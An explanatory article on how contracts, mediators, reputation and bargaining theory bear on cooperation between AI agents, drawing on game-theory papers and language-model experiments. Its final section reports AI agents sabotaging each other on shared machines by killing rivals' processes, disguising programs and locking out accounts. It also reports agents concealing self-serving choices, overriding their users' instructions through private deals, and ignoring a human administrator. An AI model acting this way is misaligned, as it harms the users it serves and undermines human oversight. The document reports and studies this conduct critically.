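A contract changes the payoffs. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give the example of a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out. The running game becomes:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

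Cooperating now earns half a point more whatever the co-player does, so it is the dominant strategy. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation dominant. Both players want to sign, because they get 2 points each with the contract and 1 each without it. Once they sign, neither defects, so neither has to pay.

The contract works because it binds the agents before they act. If agents could only give each other points voluntarily afterwards, a selfish agent would keep its points. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that voluntary gifts cannot change a game's Nash equilibria.

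### What the theory promises

The theorem by Tewolde and colleagues on repetition also covers mediators, contracts and reputation. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, a mediator or a contract can sustain that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Reputation can too, if the continuation probability is high enough. The proofs all follow the pattern of grim trigger.

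The proof for reputation relies on the standing norm, so players must also see the records of their co-players' past co-players. With simpler records, cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that no player would want to carry out.

The theorem doesn't rule out the bad equilibria. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, as it is under repetition. If everybody ignores reputations, a good reputation brings no benefit. If the co-player defects regardless, delegating to a mediator earns no more than defecting. If the co-player refuses to sign a contract, signing it has no effect.

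Christoffersen and colleagues studied a procedure in which one agent proposes a contract and the others can only accept or reject it. They proved that if the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff.

In the running game, mutual cooperation produces 4 points in total, and without a contract the other player would get 1. The proposer can add a signing fee of 1 point to the contract above, leaving the other player with 1 and itself with 3. The other player then gets 1 point whether or not it accepts, but if it refused, the proposer could lower the fee slightly to make accepting strictly better. Because the proposer keeps everything beyond the other player's 1 point, it does best when the total is as large as possible. This incentive rules out the bad equilibria but gives the proposer the whole gain. The guarantee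 fails if two or more agents can make proposals.

### Contracts between reinforcement learners

Christoffersen and colleagues also trained groups of two, four and eight selfish agents to propose, accept and play under contracts. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears the waste, a contract could give an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it removed. In Harvest, a contract could deduct up to 10 points from an agent for taking an apple from a sparse patch. In a driving game, an ambulance was stuck behind slower cars. The ambulance lost 100 points for each step of delay and a car lost only 1, so the ambulance could gain by giving the cars points to let it through.

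In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached full cooperation at all three group sizes. Standard reinforcement learning did less well in the larger Cleanup groups, probably because an agent can't tell what a contract is worth until it has learned to play under it. The researchers therefore trained the agents in two stages. The agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, then kept that behaviour fixed while they learned which contracts to propose and accept. Their total reward in Cleanup, Harvest and the driving game then matched or beat that of a single controller trained to maximise it, except in Harvest with two agents, where there were enough apples for both and hardly any dilemma to solve.

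However, the researchers decided what each contract would reward or punish, and the agents chose only the amount.

### Six language models compared

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues had language models write their own contracts and mediator plans, and compared the results with repetition and reputation. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. They told every model to maximise its own points and played all the models against each other in four social dilemmas:

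- The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs of the running example.
- In the public goods game, three players could contribute to a pool that was multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. Both received the lower number, but whoever named it gained 2 more and the other lost 2, so each wanted to undercut the other slightly.
- In the trust game, one player chose whether to invest more money with the other, who chose whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gave both 10 points. If the second player kept everything, it got 20 and the investor got nothing. If the first didn't invest and the second didn't share, each got 4.

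In the tests of repetition and reputation, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the last three rounds. Simple records showed a co-player's recent games, and fuller records also showed earlier games played by the agents that co-player had met. In the tests of mediators and contracts, each player proposed a mediator or contract, and all players voted on the proposals. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

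The table shows how much of the possible gain the models achieved, where 0 percent means that everyone defected and 100 percent that everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Reputation, simple records | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
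| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. Contracts did best overall, but the ranking depended on the game. Repetition came first in the trust game and near the top in the prisoner's dilemma. It fell behind in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. Each match-up ran only three times, so small differences in the table mean little.

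The last column comes from replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. It represents users gradually switching to whichever models earn more. All six models start with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, those that earn more than the average gain share and the others lose it.

Under repetition, mediation and contracts, this process selected for cooperation because models that used a mechanism badly also lowered their own payoffs. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best option but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable". With mediators, it achieved 24 percent of the possible gain, compared with 87 percent for Gemini with reasoning. As GPT-4o's share shrank, the remaining models more often met partners who delegated. Without a mechanism, the same process eliminated the more cooperative models, and the average fell from 7 to 2 percent.

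This calculation only reweights the results of matches already played, so no model learned during it. It shows that cooperators outperformed the other models in this group of six, but not that they would withstand a new agent built to exploit them, a question Tewolde and colleagues leave for future work.

### Why reputation did so badly

The models used each other's records to punish but not to reward. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a co-player that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a co-player that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all but the Gemini models defected in at least half of their first rounds, which gave many agents bad records from the start.

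Agents did worse when they saw a longer history. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the history from three rounds to two raised the average payoff from 1.36 to 1.54 with fuller records and from 1.41 to 1.49 with simple ones. With simple records, making the future longer by raising δ from 0.7 to 0.9 also lowered the average payoff, from 1.54 to 1.32, even though a longer future makes a good reputation more valuable. The models apparently had trouble working out what a long, nested history implied. Histories are even harder to interpret in a mixed population, because an agent that defends itself against a defector gets a defection on its own record, and every later co-player has to decide whether it was justified.

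Reputation worked much better when agents could judge each other in words. Zhu and colleagues tested eight models in a game where no pair met twice. In each pair, a donor could give up some of its own payoff to help a recipient, which then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism. Without these messages, six of the eight models never helped anyone. With them, five models helped more than 90 percent of the time, and the least helpful, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, helped 60 percent of the time.

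When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents what the digits meant, and several models did worse even then. Agents who read a written judgment don't have to work out whether a defection was justified, which may be why gossip succeeded where the CoopEval records failed. But gossip was also tested under easier conditions. The discount factor was 0.99, and each group apparently consisted of copies of one model, so cooperators did not have to deal with a less capable partner.

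Gossip can be false. Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. Most models still earned more than these two, because they checked the gossip against their own experience and gradually stopped helping the pair.

### Enforcement

In CoopEval, the experimenters' software carried out every mediator's plan and every payment. Real-world agents would need a court, a trading platform or code to do this. Repetition has the advantage that the players enforce cooperation themselves.

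In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested how much enforcement matters to newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In their game, a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the adapted product, so once the seller has spent the money, the buyer can offer almost nothing. A seller who foresees this doesn't adapt the product, and both lose the possible gain.

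A contract can solve this by giving the buyer an option to buy at $15,000 and ruling out any other sale. The buyer uses the option only if the product has been adapted, so the seller makes $7,000 by adapting it. If the contract lets the buyer decline the option and make a new offer, the seller loses this protection.

All 288 sellers adapted the product under the binding option, and none of 288 did under the renegotiable one. People behaved differently in an earlier laboratory experiment with the same numbers, where 91 percent of pairs invested under the binding option, 67 percent under the renegotiable one and 42 percent without a contract. One explanation is that people feel entitled to the price in a contract even if nobody has to pay it. The models showed no sign of this. When the researchers offered sellers very low prices for a product they had already adapted, all 768 accepted. Across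 all variations of the experiment, only 2 of the 5,194 sellers who reached the decision without a binding option adapted the product.

How the parties write their contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents crossed a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each agent started with chips of mostly one colour, so on some boards neither could finish without the other's help. When agents could only promise to pay for each other's steps, they failed to keep their promises 32 percent of the time on average, sometimes because they had run out of chips. The failure rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen3-30B.

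Without a contract, both agents finished in 61 percent of games on boards where each needed the other. The rate was 79 percent with contracts that software executed automatically, and 46 percent with contracts in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each move. The interpreting model was highly accurate, and both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. But agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer additional deals, apparently because they treated the contract as already covering what they needed. The experiment used older or smaller models playing against copies of themselves, mostly with one game per board, so the exact percentages may not carry over to current agents.

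### Who writes the contract, and who gains

In CoopEval, the models usually designed contracts that made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did. They succeeded in 94 percent of cases in the public goods game and 81 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. The trust game was harder, with success rates between 50 and 67 percent for every model except Claude, which reached 83 percent. Because the players voted on the proposals, one good proposal was often enough for the whole group.

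A contract that increases the players' total points can still leave some of them badly off. With contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 114 percent of the gain from full cooperation, while Claude earned 56 percent and GPT-4o 45 percent. A share can exceed 100 percent because contracts can transfer points between players. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts.

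Wyse and colleagues found that the form of the contract affected how the agents divided the gain. On boards where only one agent could finish alone, contracts that specified who would pay for which squares raised the weaker agent's reward by 68 percent and hardly changed the stronger agent's. When the contracts instead divided the points for finishing, only one agent received any points from the other on 39 percent of these boards. A designer can prevent such splits by limiting the size of payments, but Christoffersen and colleagues note that this may reduce the agents' total reward.

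A contract can also be worse than none. In a variation by Yao and colleagues, the seller set the price. Without a contract, every seller adapted the product and charged about $22,000. With the renegotiable option, no seller adapted it, because the buyer could insist on paying only $15,000 for an adapted product. Sellers earned more by leaving the product unchanged and charging about $10,000.

A contract that benefits everyone who signs it may still harm others. For example, two sellers could use such a contract to keep their prices high. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion.

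### When payoffs cannot change hands

The contract in the running game assumes that 1.5 points are worth as much to the player who receives them as to the one who pays. Tewolde and colleagues point out that this often fails, for instance when someone gives up an object that matters only to them. Suppose half the value of each payment is lost in transfer. A lone defector still ends up with 1.5, but the cooperator receives only 0.75, less than the 1 it would get by defecting too, since the two equal debts would cancel. Cooperating is no longer dominant, and the game becomes a stag hunt in which cooperating is better only if the co-player cooperates with probability above 1/3. A mediator avoids this problem because it chooses actions and transfers no points.

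*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) objects more broadly that when experimenters tell agents the payoffs and how to calculate them, the results largely follow from the payoff structure. An agent that buys supplies for a company may instead be told to "get a good deal" while it also tries to be helpful to the supplier, with no score for either aim.

Yao and colleagues tested part of this objection by describing their game in ordinary business language, without payoff formulas and, in half of the games, without mentioning profit. Every seller still adapted the product under the binding option, and none did under the renegotiable one. But the descriptions told the agents that there was no other buyer and that the seller could not recover the cost of adapting the product.

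## Why do agents fail to agree when a deal would benefit both?

A contract or a mediator helps only agents that can agree on one. In the prisoner's dilemma, our running example, 2 points each is an obvious deal. In many other disputes, the two sides fight even though both would prefer any of several deals.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, identified the central puzzle about war as why two sides fight when a deal would benefit both. Fighting wastes resources, so both sides would do better to settle beforehand. Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 1. The stronger side would win a fight with probability 0.6, and each side would spend resources worth 0.1 on fighting. On average, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the stronger side and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the weaker one. These add up to only 0.8, so any split that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both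 better off than a fight.

If the stronger side wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs of fighting are *c*₁ and *c*₂, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*₁ to *p* + *c*₂. It always exists if fighting is costly, both sides know the odds, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize in any proportion. So to explain a fight, we have to identify what kept the two sides from finding or keeping a deal within the range, not just show that they wanted the same thing.

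### Private information

Two sides that are both optimistic may see no deal that both would accept. If each expects to win with probability 0.7, each holds out for at least 0.6 of the prize. But Fearon argues that rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other doesn't, and both could gain by sharing it. They don't, because each also gains by exaggerating its strength.

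A fight can also break out between sides that agree on the odds. Suppose the stronger side makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand and doesn't know whether fighting would cost the weaker side 0.1 or 0.3. A weaker side with the low cost accepts any deal that leaves it 0.3, and one with the high cost accepts 0.1. Demanding 0.7 is therefore safe. Demanding 0.9 succeeds only if the cost is high, and otherwise leads to a fight worth 0.5 to the stronger side. If the cost is high with probability 0.7, the larger demand is worth

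0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

on average, so a rational stronger side makes it and ends up fighting three times in ten.

The weaker side can't prevent this by saying it has little to lose from fighting, because it would say so even if it had a lot to lose. When Russia warned Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, Germany's secretary of state had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Costly signals such as mobilising troops are more informative because a bluffer is less willing to send them, but they can also make war more likely. Some information also loses its value once the other side has it. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew much more than Russia did about how the two armies compared, but explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia prepare.

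### Deals that nobody can enforce

Two sides with no secrets can still fail to agree if one of them would later break the deal. A large advantage from striking first can cause this. Suppose the stronger side wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if the other side does, and that fighting loses each side 0.1 of the value of what they are disputing. The stronger side will attack unless a deal gives it a share of at least 0.65. The weaker side wins with probability 0.55 if it attacks first, so it needs at least 0.45. The two shares add up to 1.1. Both sides might prefer a 60:40 split to a fight, but under any split at least one of them gains by attacking. Tit-for-tat doesn't help here, because a side that the first strike destroys can't retaliate. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. He thinks a first-strike advantage more often narrows the range of deals both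 sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

He considers shifts in power a more common cause. Suppose the sides divide a new prize of 1 every round, with a discount factor of δ = 0.9, so the whole series is worth 10. If they fight, each side loses 1 and the winner takes every prize from then on. If the stronger side wins with probability 0.6, fighting is worth 5 to it and 3 to the weaker side. Both would prefer to fighting a permanent split that gives the stronger side between 0.5 and 0.7 of each prize, the same range as before.

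Now suppose that the stronger side's chance of winning will rise to 0.9 in the next round and stay there. From then on, fighting is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the weaker side, so the stronger side can keep every prize without provoking a fight. It can promise to share them, but it will have no reason to keep the promise. It can immediately hand over only the current prize, worth 1, so the weaker side does better to fight at once for 3. The weaker side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears an attack. A binding contract would solve the problem, but states have no court that can enforce one. The stronger side can sometimes solve it instead by giving up part of its new strength.

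### Stakes that cannot be divided

The sides may fail to agree because they can't split the prize, so whoever goes without it gets 0 and would rather fight. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, because the winner can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions on another issue. The sides can also draw lots. A lottery that the stronger side wins with probability 0.6 is worth 0.6 to it and 0.4 to the weaker side, which is better for both than fighting. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, and a weaker side that loses the draw gets 0 when it could still fight for 0.3. Failure to agree over an indivisible prize is therefore often a commitment problem.

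### Which deal is fair?

If none of these obstacles is present, the sides still have to choose one deal from the range. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule, now known as the Nash bargaining solution. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement. In the first example, a share of *x* for the stronger side gives the product

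(*x* − 0.5)(0.7 − *x*),

which is largest at *x* = 0.6. Each side then gains 0.1 compared with fighting.

Other rules give the same answer there, but they diverge when one deal is larger in total and another is more equal. Suppose two agents must both follow plan A or both follow plan B:

| | Column player follows A | Column player follows B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player follows A** | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |
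| **Row player follows B** | 1, 1 | 4, 4 |

Without an agreement, each gets 1. Plan A brings gains of 7 and 1, with a product of 7, and plan B brings gains of 3 and 3, with a product of 9. So if the players must choose one plan outright, the Nash solution is plan B. If they can also agree on a lottery that selects plan A with probability *q*, their average gains are 3 + 4*q* and 3 − 2*q*. The product is then largest at *q* = 3/8. Four well-known rules lead to four different agreements:

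| Rule | Aim | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Largest total payoff | 8 | 2 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain | 5.85 | 3.08 |
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 5.5 | 3.25 |
| Egalitarian | Largest gain for whoever gains least | 4 | 4 |

Each rule has an advantage that another lacks. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules require comparing one player's points with the other's. Recording the column player's payoffs in units a fifth as large would bring plan A's total to 18 and plan B's to 24, and the utilitarian choice would switch to B. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agreements wouldn't change. But the Nash solution can leave a player worse off when better outcomes become available, and removing an option that nobody would have chosen can change the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement.

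### When standards of fairness clash

Suppose two owners train their agents separately. The row player's owner wants the largest total and the column player's owner wants equality. Each agent tries to cooperate by its own standard, but one follows plan A and the other plan B, so both get 1. If each has also learned to punish departures from its standard, it may treat the other's attempt to cooperate as defection and retaliate.

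Agents can fail to agree because they follow different rules for choosing a fair deal, which Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They argue that researchers had overlooked it because the usual test games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have a single outcome that everybody recognises as cooperation. In a symmetric game, every impartial rule recommends tossing a fair coin over who gets the better deal. In an asymmetric game, impartial rules exclude some unreasonable deals but can still differ on which of the remaining deals to choose.

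Stastny and colleagues tested two learning methods in games of both kinds. One was LOLA, the opponent-shaping method. The other was a version of tit-for-tat for more complex games, in which an agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare and another that punishes a co-player for departing from the first. They compared agents that had trained together with agents that had trained in separate runs.

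In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs cooperated with each other. In another repeated game, players could coordinate on payoffs of (4, 1) or (2, 2), but both got 0 if their choices clashed. Different runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from those runs then failed to coordinate with each other. Across the asymmetric games, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents pursued the same welfare measure and sharply when they pursued different ones.

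Punishment appeared in only one of the games, an asymmetric version of the coin game. The two players could get the largest total by taking shared coins together, but this benefited one player more. By an egalitarian standard, the other player could fairly take a coin for itself now and then. The tit-for-tat agents classed some of these moves as defection and punished them. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result by either standard, a utilitarian agent paired with an inequality-averse one scored 0.12. When the two agents swapped positions, the score was 0.92. The clash probably arises only when the worse-off player is the one who objects to inequality.

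As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. When a co-player departs from the agent's current standard, the agent checks whether the move fits another standard on its list. If so, it picks again at random from the list; otherwise, it punishes the move. Two such agents scored 0.91 in the coin game. In the repeated matrix game, coordination failed only when the two lists had no standard in common.

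The weakness of this remedy is that a flexible agent ends up following the standard of an inflexible one. In the game with plans A and B, suppose that two flexible agents settle on each plan half the time. The owners' payoffs are then:

| | Column player accepts both | Column player insists on B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player accepts both** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Row player insists on A** | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

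Each owner does best to insist if the other is flexible and to be flexible if the other insists, as in Chicken. Stastny and colleagues proved more generally that making a policy robust to more standards eventually makes it exploitable. In their experiments, every agent fully knew the other's rewards and had a short, ready-made list of standards. Agents that had to infer the rewards or the standards would find it harder to tell whether the other agent was following a different standard or just being selfish.

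### Incompatible commitments

An owner can try to win such a game by committing to a demand before the other side does. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

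*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* discusses agents that can read each other's code. Reading the code makes a promise to cooperate easier to trust, but it also makes an aggressive commitment more credible and therefore more tempting. So even if transparency removes private information, the agents may still make incompatible demands.

### Improvements that need no agreement on the split

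In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for ways to reduce the damage from conflict without first settling who should get what. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents play a game that leaves every player at least as well off, no matter how they would have played the original game.

In one example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each leaves the decision to a representative. A representative can either send an army to demand the desert or hold back and defend the border. If both send armies, the countries go to war and each loses 3 units of payoff. Neither country can predict what the representatives will do, so neither can tell whether a particular split of the desert would be better than leaving the decision to them.

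The countries can instead instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home and send only a political leader to make any demand. They also pay the representatives as if two conflicting demands still led to war. The representatives then face the same choice with the same personal payoffs, so they should choose as they would have before. For the countries, the results are:

| What the representatives choose | With armies | Without armies |
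|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both hold back | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, and both gain in the first row. Each instruction must take effect only if the other country gives the same one, because a country that disarmed alone would risk being invaded.

The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful for language-model agents, whose choices can depend on how a prompt describes a game.

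The desert example includes a harmless substitute for war, which many games lack. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes how players can create one with money. In its example, a game of Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both go straight, each loses 9. Instead of driving, the players write their choices on paper. They then carry out a safe outcome worth 6 in total and use payments to give each player what the paper result would have brought.

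If both players write "straight", each loses 9 as before, but nobody has crashed and 24 points are left over. Before the game, the players sell an outsider the right to this surplus. If each writes "straight" with probability 1/6, both do so with probability 1/36, so the surplus is worth 24/36 = 2/3 on average. At that price, each player gains 1/3 for certain. The scheme needs binding payments and a buyer who can't influence the game.

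### Threats and surrogate goals

In a threat, one agent says it will harm another unless the other gives way. If the target refuses and the threatener follows through, both usually end up worse off. Oesterheld suggested in unpublished work in 2016 that agents could redirect threats to a harmless target, and Baumann developed the idea a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that the owner gives the agent but doesn't care about, so that others will threaten that goal instead of the ones the owner does care about.

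*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to treat Alice burning $100 as exactly as bad as the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob's business is unharmed. Bob could instead commit his agent to ignoring all threats, but that would take bargaining power away from Alice, and she might respond with a commitment of her own.

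Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and measured whether a model gave in to both equally often. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly. A three-step method did much better:

1. The model decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, the model rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces.
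3. In a fresh context that contains only the rewritten version, the model decides whether to give in.

Fine-tuning matched the two responses about as well as the three-step method did, but had more side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, fine-tuning changed the model's choices by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for the three-step method. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now more than two years old. No agent played Alice, so the experiment shows that a model can treat the two threats alike, but not that anyone would switch to the harmless one.

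### Credibility, higher demands and the choice among improvements

Alice will switch to threatening to burn money only if she believes that Bob's agent really minds it. If she believes that the agent minds both threats equally, she has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore describes surrogate goals that the agent values slightly more than the original. Bob's agent could also resist ordinary threats a little more firmly, but this may hurt Bob if Alice never notices the surrogate goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides rarely know exactly how attractive different threats are to each other, which makes the new goal hard to calibrate. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) address another part of the credibility problem by studying improvements that rely on promises others can check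 only afterwards.

Another objection is that agents may demand more once a clash is less harmful. In the desert example, the representatives have no reason to do this, because their own pay still falls if both make demands. But a country that chooses its representative's strategy after agreeing to disarm might pick a more aggressive one, and a co-player that foresees this may refuse to take part. One answer is to require an agent to make the same demands whether or not its co-player joins the scheme. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that this may not be enough, because an agent might demand 60 percent in both cases even if it would have demanded only 50 percent knowing in advance that the co-player would refuse. Researchers disagree about whether a good scheme must rule this out too.

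The countries also have to agree on which improvement to use. War costs each of them 3, so both would gain by replacing it with an outcome of (1, 1), (2, 0) or (0, 2). If each insists on the outcome that favours itself, they have the same dispute again. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that renegotiate when their first demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that, under certain conditions, self-interested agents would all choose the same improvement, and none would end up worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the desert example, that would guarantee each country 0 instead of −3.

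The conditions are demanding, however. Each agent must commit independently and be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. It must also not expect a co-player that rejects the scheme to punish its use. The Center on Long-Term Risk is trying to relax these conditions. It also worries that developers could rule out such schemes by accident. For example, an AI system that needs human approval to change its goals could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war that left no humans to ask.

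Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 experiments suggest that more powerful schemes make it harder for players to agree on which safe improvement to use. The experiments used 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Allowing payments made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make the players' disagreement harder to resolve, because every payment that raises one player's gain lowers the other's.

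## What do AI agents do when their instructions or needs collide?

AI agents that share a computer may be in a dispute without knowing it, whereas bargaining theory starts with two sides that know they are in one. An agent may learn of another only when its own work starts disappearing, and it then has to guess whether the cause is an attacker, a technical fault or a fellow agent with different instructions.

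### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately gave AI agents conflicting instructions. Three copies of the same Claude model each had their own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and access to a shared fourth machine, which ran a program written in Python. The researchers told one copy to rewrite the program in Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

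Each of the three copies soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing it. The mistake is understandable, because an agent that installs its own version and later finds a different one in its place sees much the same thing as it would during an attack. When it defends its work, it gives the other two the same impression. The copies began to sabotage each other by running programs that kept shutting down their rivals' software, disguising their own programs as something harmless or as another agent's work, and disabling each other's accounts.

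Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

| Outcome | How the conflict ended |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent cut off the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take any further part |
| Truce | All three agreed on a resolution |
| Unsettled | The episode ran out first |

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or stayed unresolved, and each model had dozens of unresolved episodes. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

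### How the truces came about

A truce became possible once the agents realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They had no messaging channel, so they wrote to each other in text files and in the notes attached to code changes. In many of these episodes they apologised, removed their hostile software, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had acted with integrity, while it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a background program it had disguised.

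In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the dispute themselves with a performance contest. They tested a version of the program in each language, the winner took over the codebase, and the losers accepted the result. The contest resembles the lotteries that can settle a dispute over an indivisible prize.

But the Rust agent chose a test that it expected to win, and tried to look neutral while doing so. In its private reasoning, it noted that Rust would probably win, called its own proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled", and warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". Speed is still a legitimate reason to prefer a language.

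The losing agents also gave up what their users had asked for. A commentary on the experiment, *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), treats this as a failure of delegation. The three orders were incompatible, so at least two users would have been disappointed whatever happened. The stronger complaint is that the agents made the decision. A user might have wanted TypeScript because their staff can maintain it, which a speed test doesn't measure. Asking a human instead of holding a contest would have left that choice with the users. By accepting the bargain, the losing agents came close to colluding against their own users, even though it ended a destructive fight.

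Calling in a human helps only if the agents accept what the human says. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies share a group chat and work on open-ended goals. In one game, any agent might secretly be a saboteur. A DeepSeek agent mistook bad indentation in GPT-5's code for a hidden message, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The group also expelled an agent that had suffered a technical failure. A human administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let their vote stand. The rules gave the agents a reason to be suspicious, so these cases are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work, but they show that agents from different developers can also misread each other.

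### Do more capable models settle conflicts better?

The contrast between Mythos 5 and the older models suggests that they do. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to a recurring failure to consider the other agents' goals, and a more capable model should find it easier to consider them.

However, the 98 percent describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce, and the researchers counted these as truces. Anthropic reports that Mythos-class models often locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively. One copy of Mythos Preview recognised that a lockout was "potentially harmful to real colleagues" but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the system unusable. On a live system, a lockout could do damage before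 anyone reversed it. A more capable agent is better at both recognising a misunderstanding and winning the fight, and it may win before it recognises the misunderstanding.

The models also differ in their training. The LessWrong post *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which links to the experiment of the same title, raises the possibility that Anthropic trained Mythos 5 to cooperate. If so, the truces are evidence of that training as much as of capability.

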